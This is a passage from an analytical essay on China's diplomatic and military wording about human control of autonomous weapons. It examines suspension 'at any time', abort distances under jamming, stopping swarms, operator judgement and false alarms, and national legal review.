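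The April 2025 submission goes further in that it mentions testing explicitly. In the English text, the ministry proposes a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", which suggests that riskier systems would face harder tests. The Chinese text has 风险评估测试体系, a system for risk assessment and testing, and mentions grading by level only afterwards, as a way of managing AI. Under the Chinese wording, testing would help determine how risky a system is, but riskier systems would not necessarily have to pass more tests. Neither version says what happens to a weapon that fails.

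## Controllability and the power to stop a weapon

In the 2021 position paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that the weapons concerned "must be under human control" and that countries must make efforts to ensure "human suspension at any time". Lawyers distinguish duties of result, which a state meets only by achieving something, from duties of conduct, which it meets by trying. The ministry worded human control as a duty of result and suspension as a duty of conduct. If a state gave its drones a radio link for halt orders and an enemy jammed it, the state could still say that it had made the required effort.

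### The Chinese wording and the English

Ambassador Li Song used firmer words in Chinese. In a December 2021 speech, as reported by Chinese state television, he called for 确保人工智能武器永远处于人类控制之下, "ensuring that AI weapons are forever under human control". The English sentence has no equivalent of 永远 ("forever" or "always"). But Li was summarising the paper, and he did not mention suspension in the televised version.

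On 30 November 2023 Wu Qian, a spokesman for China's Ministry of National Defense (2023), used almost the same phrase as Li, and the ministry translated it as "absolute human control". A tester could work with "forever", which describes how long people have control, because a single gap would disprove it. "Absolute" describes how much they have, and nobody has defined a scale on which control becomes absolute.

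In its July 2022 working paper, China dropped the word "efforts" and wrote that acceptable autonomous weapons "are always under human control" and "can be suspended by human beings at any time". This is the strongest wording on suspension in any of the papers, but it is part of a description of one class of weapon, and China proposed no penalty for fielding a weapon that does not fit it. The paper is in English only, but China headed an earlier copy "Unofficial Translation", so there was presumably a Chinese original. In the Chinese text of its April 2025 UN submission, China asked states to 确保由人控制相关武器系统 ("ensure that people control the relevant weapon systems"). That clause does not include the word "forever" or mention halting a weapon.

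The Defence Ministry returned to the subject on 11 March 2026, when a journalist asked about reports that the US Department of War was demanding unrestricted use of AI from American technology companies, and that US forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. The spokesman, Jiang Bin, answered that giving algorithms power over life and death could lead to a loss of control like the one in the film *The Terminator*. China's Ministry of National Defense (2026) published a bilingual text, *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*, whose two versions differ. In the Chinese, Jiang said that military uses of AI should be 由人主导, "led by people". The English has "human primacy" and includes a clause missing from the Chinese, "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". Xinhua, the state news agency, repeated that clause to foreign readers the same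 day in *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

A translator may have added the ministry's usual line. Still, a general who plans a campaign and lets drones finish their attacks alone is arguably "leading" the use of AI, but it is much harder to say that he controls each drone. Neither version mentions suspension. Jiang was also criticising the United States, so his answer is weak evidence of what the PLA requires of its own weapons.

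### Directing, limiting and stopping

"Control" can mean at least three powers over a weapon. People direct a weapon when they send it new orders in flight, such as a different target. They limit it when they decide before launch what it may attack, where and for how long. They stop it when they make it break off an attack. In its position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2021) recommended limits on types of target and on the duration, area, scale and situations of use, and separately listed a requirement for effective human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation.

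| Power | How to test it | What happens when the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| To direct | Change the target in mid-flight and time the response | People lose the power |
| To limit | Place a suitable target just outside the permitted area, or let the permitted time run out | The limits remain in the weapon's memory |
| To stop | Send halt orders in every phase of the flight | People lose the power, unless the weapon breaks off by itself |

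Limits set in advance still work under jamming, but an enemy can broadcast false satellite-navigation signals that make a drone register a position inside its permitted area when it is two kilometres outside. Such limits also don't account for events that nobody foresaw when setting them. If they were set in the morning and a school bus broke down beside the target in the afternoon, only directing or stopping the drone would help.

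A commander's power over a weapon can depend on the mode in use. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, quotes a senior designer at CASIC, a state-owned missile maker, who expected commanders to control future cruise missiles "in a real-time manner", to use "a fire-and-forget mode", or to add tasks in flight. In fire-and-forget mode, a commander can control the missile only through limits set before launch. Testers would therefore have to examine every mode that troops can select. A statement that the missile "can be" under human control would be true even if troops never used a mode that allows it.

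Stopping also means different things for different machines. A ground robot can brake and stand still, and a small drone with four rotors can hover. A drone with fixed wings has to keep moving, so it must climb away and circle. A missile in its final dive may only be able to steer for empty ground or blow itself up. Its crew can terminate the attack but can't suspend it, if "suspend" means being able to resume later. China used both words in the 2022 paper, in which nobody can terminate an unacceptable weapon but people can suspend an acceptable one. Taken literally, neither description fits a missile whose crew can only make it self-destruct. China probably did not intend this, but a tester would need to know whether destroying the weapon counts as suspending it.

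### The last point for an abort

"At any time" is a claim that testers can check. Suppose a drone is flying at 50 metres per second towards a truck when a bus pulls up beside it. The operator wants to call off the attack, and several delays add up:

- 1 second for the video to reach the operator,
- 8 seconds for the operator to recognise the bus and decide,
- 1 second for the command to reach the drone,
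- 2 seconds for the drone to turn away.

If *v* is the drone's speed and τ the total delay, the distance it covers in the meantime is

d = vτ = 50 × 12 = 600 metres.

The last point for an abort is therefore 600 metres from the target. If the bus arrives when the drone is 700 metres away, the operator can still save it, but at 500 metres it is too late. A faster weapon must be aborted farther from the target. At 250 metres per second, it travels three kilometres in the same 12 seconds.

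The result depends heavily on when the testers start the clock. If they start it when the operator presses the button, they measure only the last 3 seconds, or 150 metres, and the weapon looks four times better than it is. They also need operators who don't know in advance that a bus is coming.

If an enemy jams the link over the last kilometre, no halt order can reach the drone during the 20 seconds it takes to cover that distance. The promise of "human suspension at any time" cannot be kept during those seconds unless the drone aborts the attack when it loses the link. A halt order must arrive before the drone is 1,000 metres from the target, and the video, the decision and the transmission together take 10 seconds, in which the drone flies 500 metres. The operator can therefore act only on what the camera captures at least 1,500 metres from the target.

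An automatic abort is an obvious remedy, but engineers must decide how long the drone should wait before it treats the link as lost. Radio links often drop out for a moment without any enemy action. Suppose this happens ten times on an attack flight, and that the length of each dropout follows an exponential distribution with an average of one second. If the drone waits *k* seconds, the chance that none of the ten causes a needless abort is

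(1 − e^(−k))^10.

The drone then needs another 2 seconds to turn away, so jamming that begins within 50 × (k + 2) metres of the target comes too late to trigger an abort.

| Waiting time | Flights without a needless abort | Distance within which jamming comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1% | 150 m |
| 3 seconds | 60% | 250 m |
| 5 seconds | 93% | 350 m |

In this example, a cautious setting makes the drone almost useless, and a practical one leaves a longer period in which nothing can stop it. Whatever the waiting time, if the drone always breaks off when it loses its link, an enemy with a good enough jammer can defeat every attack.

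No weapon that takes time to respond to a halt order can literally be stopped "at any time". A state could instead say that people can halt a certain drone up to 12 seconds before impact, with a probability of at least 0.99, against a jammer of stated power at a stated distance. Testers could then send halt orders and count how many succeed.

They would have to spread the orders sensibly. Suppose they send 299 at regular intervals over flights that last 30 minutes each. The last 20 seconds are about 1 per cent of the flight, so only about three of the orders fall there. If all three fail and the other 296 succeed, the weapon has a success rate of 99 per cent even though nobody can stop it in the last kilometre. "At any time" refers to the worst moment of the flight, not the average one. If P(t) is the chance that an order sent at time *t* succeeds, and *p* is the required level, the condition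 is

min P(t) ≥ p,

where the minimum covers every moment up to the last point for an abort. In practice the testers would divide the flight into launch, cruise, search and final approach, and collect enough trials in each.

### Takeover and lost links in Chinese technical writing

Chinese drones already have some automatic responses to trouble. The designer of the GJ-1, an armed drone of the Chinese air force, called it "highly intelligent" and said it could land by itself when it met unexpected conditions, according to Kania. He was describing his own product and gave no trial results. Landing or returning to base is also designed mainly to save the drone. It protects people near the target only if it remains available after the drone begins its final approach, which is when a designer has most reason to switch it off.

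Taking over from the machine requires enough operators. Lü, Ran and colleagues (2024), in *有人/无人机智能协同*, reviewed research on teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft for Beihang University and a research institute of CETC, a state electronics company. They wrote that operators at ground stations still controlled most drones, and that some drones needed two or more operators. The teams they describe would reverse that ratio, with one crew looking after several drones. In the example above, an operator who needs 8 seconds for each decision and has five drones attacking at once does not get to the fifth for 32 seconds. The total delay for that drone is 44 seconds, so the last point at which it can be aborted is 2,200 metres from the target. A single button that halts all five would remove the queue, but it would also call off the four attacks that were going well.

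Lü and colleagues also mention that a crewed aircraft trying to slip through enemy defences has to keep radio silence to avoid early detection by radar. The pilot may therefore have good reason not to use a working radio. A trial on a friendly range, where the crew can transmit safely, would not reveal this problem.

Their review pays particular attention to methods for controlling aircraft together over a network with limited bandwidth. Limited bandwidth matters for stopping a weapon because a halt order takes only a few bytes, whereas live video takes millions of bits per second. Under moderate jamming, a drone may still receive the order after its video has broken up. The operator can then stop the attack but can no longer see whether they should. Testers who check only whether the command gets through would pass this drone.

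Communication links also fail without enemy action. *Interference management for UAV swarms* (2025), a Chinese review, divides disturbances into electromagnetic interference, sensing errors, and changes in the environment such as weather and terrain. These overlap and together weaken a swarm's communication, sensing and control. The review largely covers civilian work such as surveying, city deliveries and disaster mapping, and describes these disturbances as holding drones back from tasks that require high reliability. Testers who try jamming and strong wind only separately could therefore miss a combination of the two that prevents a halt order from working.

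Stopping a weapon is much harder under water, because radio waves hardly penetrate the sea. Kania describes reports of a classified Chinese programme, the 912 Project, to develop submarines that use AI, though fully autonomous ones appeared to be a distant aim in 2020. If such a vessel carried weapons, its commanders could usually reach it only when it came near the surface or within range of an acoustic signal. They could set limits on it before departure, but they would be unable to stop it for hours or days at a stretch, so "human suspension at any time" would not be possible.

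### Stopping a swarm

Many of the swarms that Chinese engineers study have no central computer to switch off. Zhao and colleagues note that these swarms rely on networks the drones form among themselves. In *Overview of the Development of Distributed Cross-Domain Collaborative Unmanned Operations Technology*, Wei, He and colleagues see uncrewed combat systems moving from central platforms to distributed networks, and from simple tasks to core combat missions. Wei serves in a PLA unit in Beijing. A distributed network is harder to destroy because it has no headquarters for an enemy to hit, but this also means that an order to stop has to reach every member.

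If each of 50 drones receives and obeys a halt order with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stop is

0.99^50 = 0.61.

In about four attempts out of ten, at least one armed drone flies on. For a 99 per cent chance that the whole swarm stops, each drone would need a probability of stopping of about 0.9998. Jamming makes the failures less independent, because the drones closest to the jammer tend to miss the stop order together. The drones still flying would then be clustered in one place, quite possibly the part of the swarm nearest the enemy's positions and any civilians nearby.

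Drones can also pass the order on. One of the methods that Lü and colleagues highlight is pinning control, in which an operator steers a few members of a network and the rest follow their neighbours. In a simple standard form, each drone *i* adjusts its heading x_i at the rate

c Σ_j a_ij (x_j − x_i) + c d_i (s − x_i).

Here *s* is the heading the operator wants, such as the way home, and *c* is the strength of the adjustment. The number a_ij is 1 if drone *i* receives signals from drone *j* and 0 otherwise, while d_i is 1 only for drones that the operator reaches directly. The left-hand term turns each drone towards its neighbours' headings, and the right-hand term turns a few of them towards home. In a connected swarm, all 50 drones eventually turn round. But if jamming cuts off 12 drones and the operator can't reach any of them, d_i is 0 for all 12, so they keep matching one another's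 headings and the order has no effect on them.

Relaying a stop order also takes time. If each relay adds half a second and the order passes through eight drones to reach the last one, that drone gets it 4 seconds late and has flown another 200 metres. Testers should therefore record when the last drone stops, rather than the first drone's stopping time or the average.

Public Chinese figures for how often a military drone or swarm obeyed a halt order under jamming are hard to find. The PLA has a good reason to keep them secret, because an enemy could use them to decide when to jam. The CICC standard on verification testing would be a natural place for such a measurement. Another standard in the series, on the overall architecture of cooperating uncrewed systems, lists autonomy first among its general requirements.

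### The Party's command and the enemy's jammer

There is a serious argument that China means what it says about control. The PLA belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and swears to "obey the Party's command". Kania had already expected the PLA's centralised command culture to make it wary of machines it could not control, and added in 2020 that leaders may also fear losing the Party's "absolute command". A swarm that crossed a border without orders would bypass the Central Military Commission, which has the authority to make that decision. The argument is strong partly because even leaders who cared nothing for foreign civilians would want their weapons to stop when told to.

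However, this argument is about who gives the orders, and it could also support the opposite conclusion. A leadership that distrusts its officers might consider a machine that carries out a central plan exactly to be safer than an officer, because software does not defect or interpret instructions to suit a local commander. Kania does not go that far, but she warns that the PLA could put expediency ahead of safety if a human in the loop became a liability.

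Jamming and speed are the most likely reasons an operator would be unable to stop a weapon, and China acknowledged something close to this in its 2022 paper. It wrote that autonomy mainly serves to make military operations less dependent on "human and external resources" and to help weapons survive and adapt. A weapon that relies on a radio link to an operator depends on both. In the same paper, China asked that people always be able to suspend a weapon and explained why an army would want weapons that need people less.

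Military texts suggest the same. A July 2021 PLA Daily article (81.cn, 2021) describes drone and counter-drone warfare as two sides of a new kind of combat. It calls for stealthy, long-endurance drones that strike fast and get through an opponent's defences, citing the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan used drones to attack Armenian air defences. Such drones operate where communication links are least dependable. *Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su, 2024) appeared in People's Navy, the Chinese navy's newspaper, in a series meant to explain Xi Jinping's call to "accelerate the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces". Since the Party's leader is asking for more uncrewed weapons, obeying the Party does not obviously require restraining them.

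The budget supports this reading. On 10 March 2026, one day before Jiang Bin's statement on human primacy, a military spokesman named intelligentisation among the priorities for defence spending for the first time, Guo (2026) reported in *国防支出首提“智能化”* for the Global Times. The article also says that uncrewed equipment, counter-drone systems and electronic jammers have all appeared in recent exercises. The PLA therefore trains with the kinds of devices that would cut its own links in a war, and it must know how easily those links fail. An expert Guo interviewed said the move to intelligent equipment had only just begun. *2025年无人机热点回眸*, a review of the year in drones by Duan, Mei and colleagues, lists autonomy and low cost among the main directions of development.

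PLA writers reconcile Party command with autonomous weapons by giving people and machines different jobs. Iida (2020), of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, surveyed their work in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* and found that they expected uncrewed weapons to do most of the fighting, while people withdrew from the front to make strategic decisions and command campaigns, with AI supporting their judgement. Two civilian scholars, Jia and Wang (2020), argued in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* that AI speeds up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and favours decentralised networks at the campaign and tactical levels. Under such a division, the Party could keep absolute command over whether and where to fight but still be unable to call back a particular drone in the last kilometre of its flight.

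The argument from Party command is therefore convincing for wars and campaigns but much weaker for the final seconds of an attack, where the 2021 and 2022 wording is hardest to satisfy. China is not necessarily unusual in this. Kania found no clear evidence that the PLA was keener than other militaries to remove people from decisions. She expected it to keep them involved in the near term, partly because the technology was not good enough to work without them. That reason has weakened since 2020 as the technology has improved.

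How an armed drone is set to respond when it loses its link during an attack would show which motive prevails. An army that put control first would make it break off, while one that feared jamming more would let it continue. In 2020 Kania knew of no Chinese counterpart to the US directive that regulates autonomy in weapons, and she pointed out that nobody can judge a drone's autonomy from its appearance. But China has sold armed drones widely, and the maker of the CH-4 has opened factories for that model in Pakistan, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia. Any foreign buyer could jam its own drone over a test range and watch whether it turned away, although the export version may not have the same settings as the one the PLA flies.

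## Human judgment and human-machine interaction

In its 2016 paper, China rejected "such vague concepts as 'human judgement' or 'meaningful human control'", which other governments and campaigners were using to describe the role people should play in an attack by an autonomous weapon. It wrote that this role "requires a strict definition", but did not supply one in that paper or in its 2021 and 2022 papers. The later papers instead used the term "human-machine interaction" for the ways people set, supervise and correct a weapon, from design to use.

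### A replacement for "human judgement"

China had a point in 2016 about "human judgment", which is the American term. Since 2012 a US Department of Defense directive has required designers to let troops exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use a weapon. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States said it chose this wording deliberately to permit weapons whose programs make "decisions" about targeting. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) quotes another American description of appropriate judgment as "a flexible term", with no fixed level that applies in every context. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a ship's crew under missile attack has less time than the operator of a drone over a town. But a tester can't fail a weapon for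 leaving people too little judgment if nobody has set a minimum.

China did not coin the replacement term, "human-machine interaction". In 2018 it was part of an agenda heading at the GGE, and Chinese delegates spoke under that heading on 11 April and 28 August, according to the lists of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). A year later the convention's parties included the term in their guiding principles. States can easily agree on it because it implies only that people and machines affect each other and leaves open which of them decides. Acheson and Pytlak (2022) reported in *Autonomous weapons and questions of ethics, control, and accountability* that, at an informal meeting in June 2022, France liked the idea of making it the overarching theme of whatever the group adopted.

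In 2021 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked countries to consider the combat environment and the weapon's characteristics, then "implement necessary human-machine interaction across the entire life cycle of weapons". China repeated this almost word for word in July 2022. The phrase is vague by the standard China set in 2016. Like the American "appropriate", "necessary" doesn't specify how much interaction is required, so somebody has to decide. The 2022 paper left specific measures to each country, "based on their own national situation".

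The words "life cycle" also make the request easier to meet. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists three main forms of control: limits on the weapon, limits on where people use it, and human-machine interaction during use. China's phrase covers interaction well beyond use, such as an engineer deciding how certain the software must be before it reports a target, or a mechanic loading an update. A state could therefore describe a great deal of human-machine interaction even for a drone that nobody watches after launch.

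In June 2022 the Chinese delegation made the term more specific by proposing to examine human-machine interaction in three dimensions that it considered interlinked: physical characteristics, environmental impacts, and the capacity to learn and evolve. Testers could use all three. The weapon's speed limits how long an operator has to decide, the surroundings determine how many harmless objects resemble targets, and an operator's experience with a weapon can become outdated as the weapon learns. However, the dimensions cover only the weapon and its surroundings, not the operator, who may be tired, badly informed or watching several screens.

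China's CCW paper of November 2025 calls for a "people centered" approach but does not mention human judgment, human-machine interaction or training for operators of autonomous weapons.

### Who said "meaningful human control"?

China called the phrase "Meaningful Human Control" vague in 2016 and did not use it in its 2021 position paper, July 2022 working paper or November 2025 paper. The 2021 and 2022 papers refer simply to "human control". Some accounts nonetheless attribute the phrase to China. In a March 2026 Lieber Institute article, for example, Mako writes that China has "held to a clear line" at the GGE that autonomous weapons must stay under "Meaningful Human Control".

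The best evidence for Mako's account comes from the June 2022 meeting, where, according to Acheson and Pytlak, China said it found concepts such as "meaningful human control" inspiring and constructive. That is a clear change of tone since 2016. But the delegation was commenting on others' ideas at an informal online meeting, and China left the phrase out of the working paper it submitted the following month.

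Mako defines meaningful human control as people keeping enough "oversight, judgment, and accountability" over critical functions, especially the choice of target. China's papers call for "human control" and demand that people be able to suspend the weapon, but they don't demand that people be able to judge its targets. Attributing "meaningful human control" to China therefore attributes a requirement it has not made in these papers. Mako also quotes "appropriate" human involvement as China's term, but the 2022 paper uses "necessary".

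### Knowing whether to stop

Control, in this context, is the ability to make a decision take effect, while judgement is the ability to make the right decision with the information and time available. Suppose a drone has a perfect radio link and turns away the moment its operator presses a button. Its software reports a tank, but the screen shows a grey rectangle under some trees. The operator has control but not enough information to judge whether to stop the attack.

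China's 2016 argument against LAWS implied a need for human judgement, even though China disliked the term. It wrote that such a weapon "is incapable of proportionate decisions", meaning it can't weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack, so a person has to. In its 2022 paper, China said that acceptable weapons comply with proportionality and may have "a high degree of autonomy", but it did not say who should weigh harm against advantage.

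The operator's task can be hard even when the detector is accurate. Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 objects, 20 of which are military targets. Its detector finds 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else, so it raises 19 correct alarms and 0.05 × 980 = 49 false ones. An operator who approves all 68 alarms is wrong 72 per cent of the time, even though the maker can truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy for both targets and non-targets.

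In general, if *b* is the share of objects that are targets, *s* the share of targets the detector finds and *f* the share of other objects it wrongly flags, then

P(target | alarm) = sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

With b = 0.02, s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, this is 0.019 / 0.068, or about 28 per cent. The result depends heavily on *b*, which is determined by the place rather than the drone.

| Targets among 1,000 objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
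|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| 2 | about 2 | about 50 | 96% |

On a test range where half the vehicles are military, operators would learn that they can trust nearly every alarm. If they then used the same drone over a road with 20 military vehicles among 1,000 objects, their habit of approving alarms would lead them to approve many false ones.

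Engineers could make the detector more cautious. A stricter setting might find only 80 per cent of the targets but wrongly flag just 1 per cent of other objects. The drone would then raise 16 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, and the share of false alarms would fall from 72 to 38 per cent, but the army would miss three more targets. Choosing between the settings is a moral and military decision, and somebody makes it long before the operator starts work. Bode and colleagues make a related point about target profiles, the patterns of weight, sound or radar reflection by which a weapon recognises its targets. A broad profile misses fewer targets but takes in more objects that nobody intended to hit, and developers do not necessarily disclose how broad a profile they chose. These early decisions are a good argument for China's interest in the whole life cycle, because a tester who examines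 only the operator will miss some of the most important human decisions.

People have died because operators misread or trusted a machine's output. Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* recounts two such cases, which a speaker named Lewis described at an event during the April 2018 GGE session. In one, an approaching aircraft was incorrectly classified as hostile, and an operator acted on the classification, killing the pilot. The other began when a Predator drone's crew mistook a vehicle full of civilians for an ambush. A better stop button would not have solved the problem in either case.

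### What a trial of judgement would record

Testers could show operators the 68 alarms and record how long each decision takes, how many false alarms each operator approves, and how many alarms each operator rejects.

The first factor is time, because it limits all the others. If the drone passes the 1,000 objects in ten minutes, an alarm arrives every 9 seconds on average, which is barely enough for an operator who needs 8 seconds to recognise an object and decide. An operator with five such drones has less than 2 seconds per alarm. In practice, alarms would also bunch together, for example when a drone crosses a car park, so testers should record the shortest intervals as well as the average.

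The number of overrides isn't enough to measure whether a person is thinking independently, even though someone who often disagrees with the machine seems to be. Two imaginary operators illustrate why.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms overridden, out of 68 | 40 | 40 |
| Correct alarms approved, out of 19 | 18 | 8 |
| False alarms approved, out of 49 | 10 | 20 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 36% | 71% |

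Both reject 40 alarms, but B does no better than someone who picks 28 alarms at random and approves them. A more useful score is

J = (share of correct alarms approved) − (share of false alarms approved).

Operator A scores 18/19 − 10/49, or 0.74, and operator B scores 0.01. Anyone who approves every alarm or rejects every alarm scores 0. A high score does not make the weapon acceptable, because even A approves ten attacks on the wrong objects. A separate limit on false approvals would still be necessary.

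To find out whether the alarms mislead people, testers need a comparison group that sees the same pictures without alarms. If the unaided group mistakes 12 of the 49 harmless objects for targets and the group with alarms mistakes 25, the alarms have caused about 13 additional mistakes. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion because a machine made it.

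Trust is harder to measure, because operators may say on a questionnaire that they are sceptical and then approve everything. Testers could change the detector halfway through a trial, without warning, so that it wrongly flags 10 per cent of other objects instead of 5, giving 98 false alarms for every 19 correct ones. Operators whose trust depends on the machine's performance should then approve a smaller share of alarms, and testers can count how many alarms it takes before they start to do so. Testers could also repeat the trial with one, three and five drones per operator to find the workload at which J begins to fall.

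Such trials need many objects. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an operator approves fewer than 1 in 20 false alarms, the operator has to reject 59 in a row, by the formula for faultless trials. At 49 false alarms per 1,000 objects, this takes about 1,200 objects for one operator on one kind of road. Testers could save time by showing mostly false alarms, but operators would soon notice and start rejecting everything.

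### In, on or out of the loop

Military writers usually describe the operator's role by its place in a decision "loop". A weapon with a person in the loop attacks only after the person approves. A weapon with a person on the loop attacks unless the person vetoes it in time. A weapon with nobody in or on the loop attacks without approval or the chance of a veto.

Requiring approval and allowing a veto lead to different results when the operator falls behind. Suppose the operator gets through 48 of the 68 alarms before time runs out. If the weapon needs approval to attack, the other 20 alarms lead to no attacks. If it attacks unless the operator vetoes it, they lead to 20 attacks, about 14 of them on the wrong objects.

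China's 2022 description of acceptable weapons allows either human approval of each target or human supervision with a veto. It requires that a person be able to suspend the weapon at any time, but not that anyone approve each target beforehand. Mako concludes that China's position is closer to supervision "on the loop" than to direct human approval of every targeting decision, and the text supports him on this point.

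Some Chinese military writing treats human approval as a temporary arrangement. *The China AI and Autonomy Report*, an American newsletter, describes a Chinese article on the command of autonomous weapons in which "human-in-the-loop" is an intermediate stage, which implies a later stage in which the person does less. A single article does not establish PLA policy, but this one is consistent with the expectation among PLA writers that people will withdraw from the front and concentrate on command.

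Other Chinese experts are more cautious. CSET surveyed Chinese journals and found that many contributors had misgivings about using insufficiently trustworthy AI in military settings, contrary to how some American discussions portray Chinese views. Lawfare describes Chinese scholars who fear that the pace of AI-enabled operations and the delegation of decisions to machines could make a conflict escalate uncontrollably. These concerns are a reason to keep people involved, but they are mostly about whether the machine is trustworthy. Operators can also trust a reliable machine too little or an unreliable one too much, and only a trial with operators would reveal this.

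Bode and colleagues draw on human factors research to set three conditions for meaningful control. Operators need to understand how the targeting system reaches its results, know enough about the situation, and be able to scrutinise what the machine proposes. Their evidence comes largely from air-defence systems, whose operators often have little time to veto an attack. They argue that the operator's role in these systems has become smaller and more complex, and that the three conditions are not met in practice. A similar problem could arise with Chinese loitering munitions such as the CH-901, the CM-501 and the WS-43, which can reportedly fly by themselves and identify and locate targets. It is unclear from this description whether an operator must approve the attack, or how much the operator can see.

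### Responsibility and training

In the 2021 paper, the Foreign Ministry asked countries to treat the human as "the final subject of responsibility" and to establish an "accountability mechanism for AI". China's civilian ethical norms for AI, issued less than three months earlier, contain the same principle and call for such a mechanism, so the diplomats may well have borrowed the passage. The principle rules out blaming the machine, a point states at the GGE had already agreed on in their guiding principles.

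The phrase "final subject of responsibility" does not settle which human is responsible. In June 2022 China said that responsibility and accountability must apply to the people who research, develop, manufacture, deploy and use autonomous weapons. This is sensible, because an engineer's choice of setting can lead to a false alarm. But when five groups share responsibility, each can blame the other four. China's working paper the following month did not repeat the phrase or mention an accountability mechanism.

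Human Rights Watch (2018) told the GGE that it would be "legally difficult and often unfair" to hold a person responsible for the unforeseeable actions of an autonomous robot. To remedy this, it called for human control over the selection and engagement of targets in individual attacks. The false-alarm example suggests that such control is not enough by itself, because it is fair to hold operators responsible only if they could have decided better. An operator who approves 68 targets at 9 seconds each controls every attack and is an obvious person to blame, but may have had no real chance to tell the 49 false alarms from the 19 correct ones.

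The United States argued at the June 2022 meeting that an autonomous weapon could log its operations, which would help later investigations. If the log also recorded what the operator's screen showed and how many seconds passed before each approval, investigators could distinguish a careless operator from an overloaded one. Testers could use the same data, so it would help if engineers built the log before the first trial.

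China's wording on training became stronger. In 2021 China asked countries to "conduct necessary training for operators". In July 2022 it wrote that people who "develop and use" these weapons "must receive comprehensive and systematic training, and observe ethics and relevant laws". Including developers is useful because they choose the settings of a weapon's detector. Neither paper specifies what trainees should be able to do after training or mentions a pass-fail examination.

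Training can improve an operator's judgement only up to a point. A trained operator knows that most alarms on a civilian road are false and checks each one more carefully. But if the picture is too blurred to distinguish a bus from a tank, the operator still cannot tell which alarms are false. The operator can then reject all of them, which makes the weapon useless, or approve some by guesswork. A sharper camera or a slower drone may be a better remedy than more training.

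### A study of Chinese practice

Qiao-Franco and Bode have studied most directly how people in China understand human-machine interaction. They examined what Chinese actors do in the economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy, and interviewed Chinese delegates to the GGE. They assume that norms come from practice as well as from treaties. For example, if engineers keep building weapons that give operators a few seconds to veto an attack, and armies keep buying them, that amount of control comes to seem appropriate.

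They found that the Chinese understanding of human-machine interaction has "many shades of grey". Competing practices in the four areas pull China's position on LAWS in different directions. For instance, diplomats support a legal ban but also promote a narrow definition that separates LAWS from uses of AI that China considers "beneficial". On this account, vague phrases like "necessary human-machine interaction" may partly reflect domestic disagreement. That is compatible with the "strategic use of ambiguity" that Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson identified, because a phrase that several institutions can accept also gives China flexibility in negotiations.

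Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson also found that the Chinese debate prioritises "Party-led human control". The judgement that matters most in that debate may therefore be a leader's or commander's, rather than that of the operator who has 9 seconds to look at a screen. Diplomats from other countries may take "human control" to mean control by the operator. Qiao-Franco told Radboud University that "everyone wants to maintain human control over all weapons" but that countries differ over what this means.

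In their comparison of China, Russia and the United States, Bode, Qiao-Franco and colleagues write that the Chinese delegation at the GGE's meetings showed no clear urgency about a binding instrument. They think China's support for a ban has more to do with the danger of technologically stronger rivals than with robots escaping human control. They also read the 2021 paper as support for an agreement not to develop fully autonomous weapons that people can't suspend. This reading goes further than the text, in which the ministry proposed no ban on development.

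Studies of this kind can't show how well Chinese operators judge targets. Bode's team reads manufacturers' press releases and technical brochures, interviews company representatives and compares military systems with similar civilian ones, according to the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*. Researchers can't observe Chinese military exercises directly. A brochure may state that an operator confirms each target, but it is unlikely to include how many false targets operators confirmed in trials. Bode found that people often spoke more openly after major failures, such as when air defences hit their own side. China's armed forces have not fought a war recently, so they have had fewer occasions for failures that outsiders would hear about.

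## Assessment and legal review left to each state

China's Foreign Ministry asked "countries" in 2021 to improve their own capacity for assessment, and a year later China left the specific measures to each country. In its papers on autonomous weapons, China has not named any body that should test them, or anyone outside a government who should see the results. The government that wants a weapon therefore also tests it, judges whether it is lawful and decides what to publish.

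### Legal review in China's papers

In April 2016 several governments were suggesting that better national legal reviews of weapons could answer the concerns about LAWS. In *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a briefing for the campaign group Article 36, Minor (2016) described these suggestions and called the sharing of review procedures "welcome and necessary". That December China granted that reviews had "a positive role to play" but said they could not settle the concerns, because they differ from state to state and their findings have "no binding legal force". It wanted a binding protocol to fill this gap.

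Every party to Additional Protocol I is legally required to carry out reviews, and a state that finds a weapon unlawful in all circumstances can't lawfully use it. But no state has to accept another's finding, even when both have reviewed the same model of drone.

In April 2018 China again saw some value in national reviews, but it no longer asked for a protocol to make up for their weaknesses. Kania noted in Lawfare that the new paper merely stressed "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms".

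The 2021 position paper does not mention reviews. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked countries to ensure that "new weapons and their methods or means of warfare" comply with IHL, which echoes Article 36 but leaves out the procedure. In July 2022 China wrote that countries should decide on "their own specific measures and implementation mechanism", and offered exchanges through case studies and scenario workshops. In such a workshop, officers from several countries might compare the tests they would require for a fictional drone that loses its link over a town, which would teach them about one another's methods without revealing anything about their countries' own drones.

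China's November 2025 paper calls for "strengthening national responsibilities" and for more sharing of experience in policy and law enforcement. It does not mention testing or legal review.

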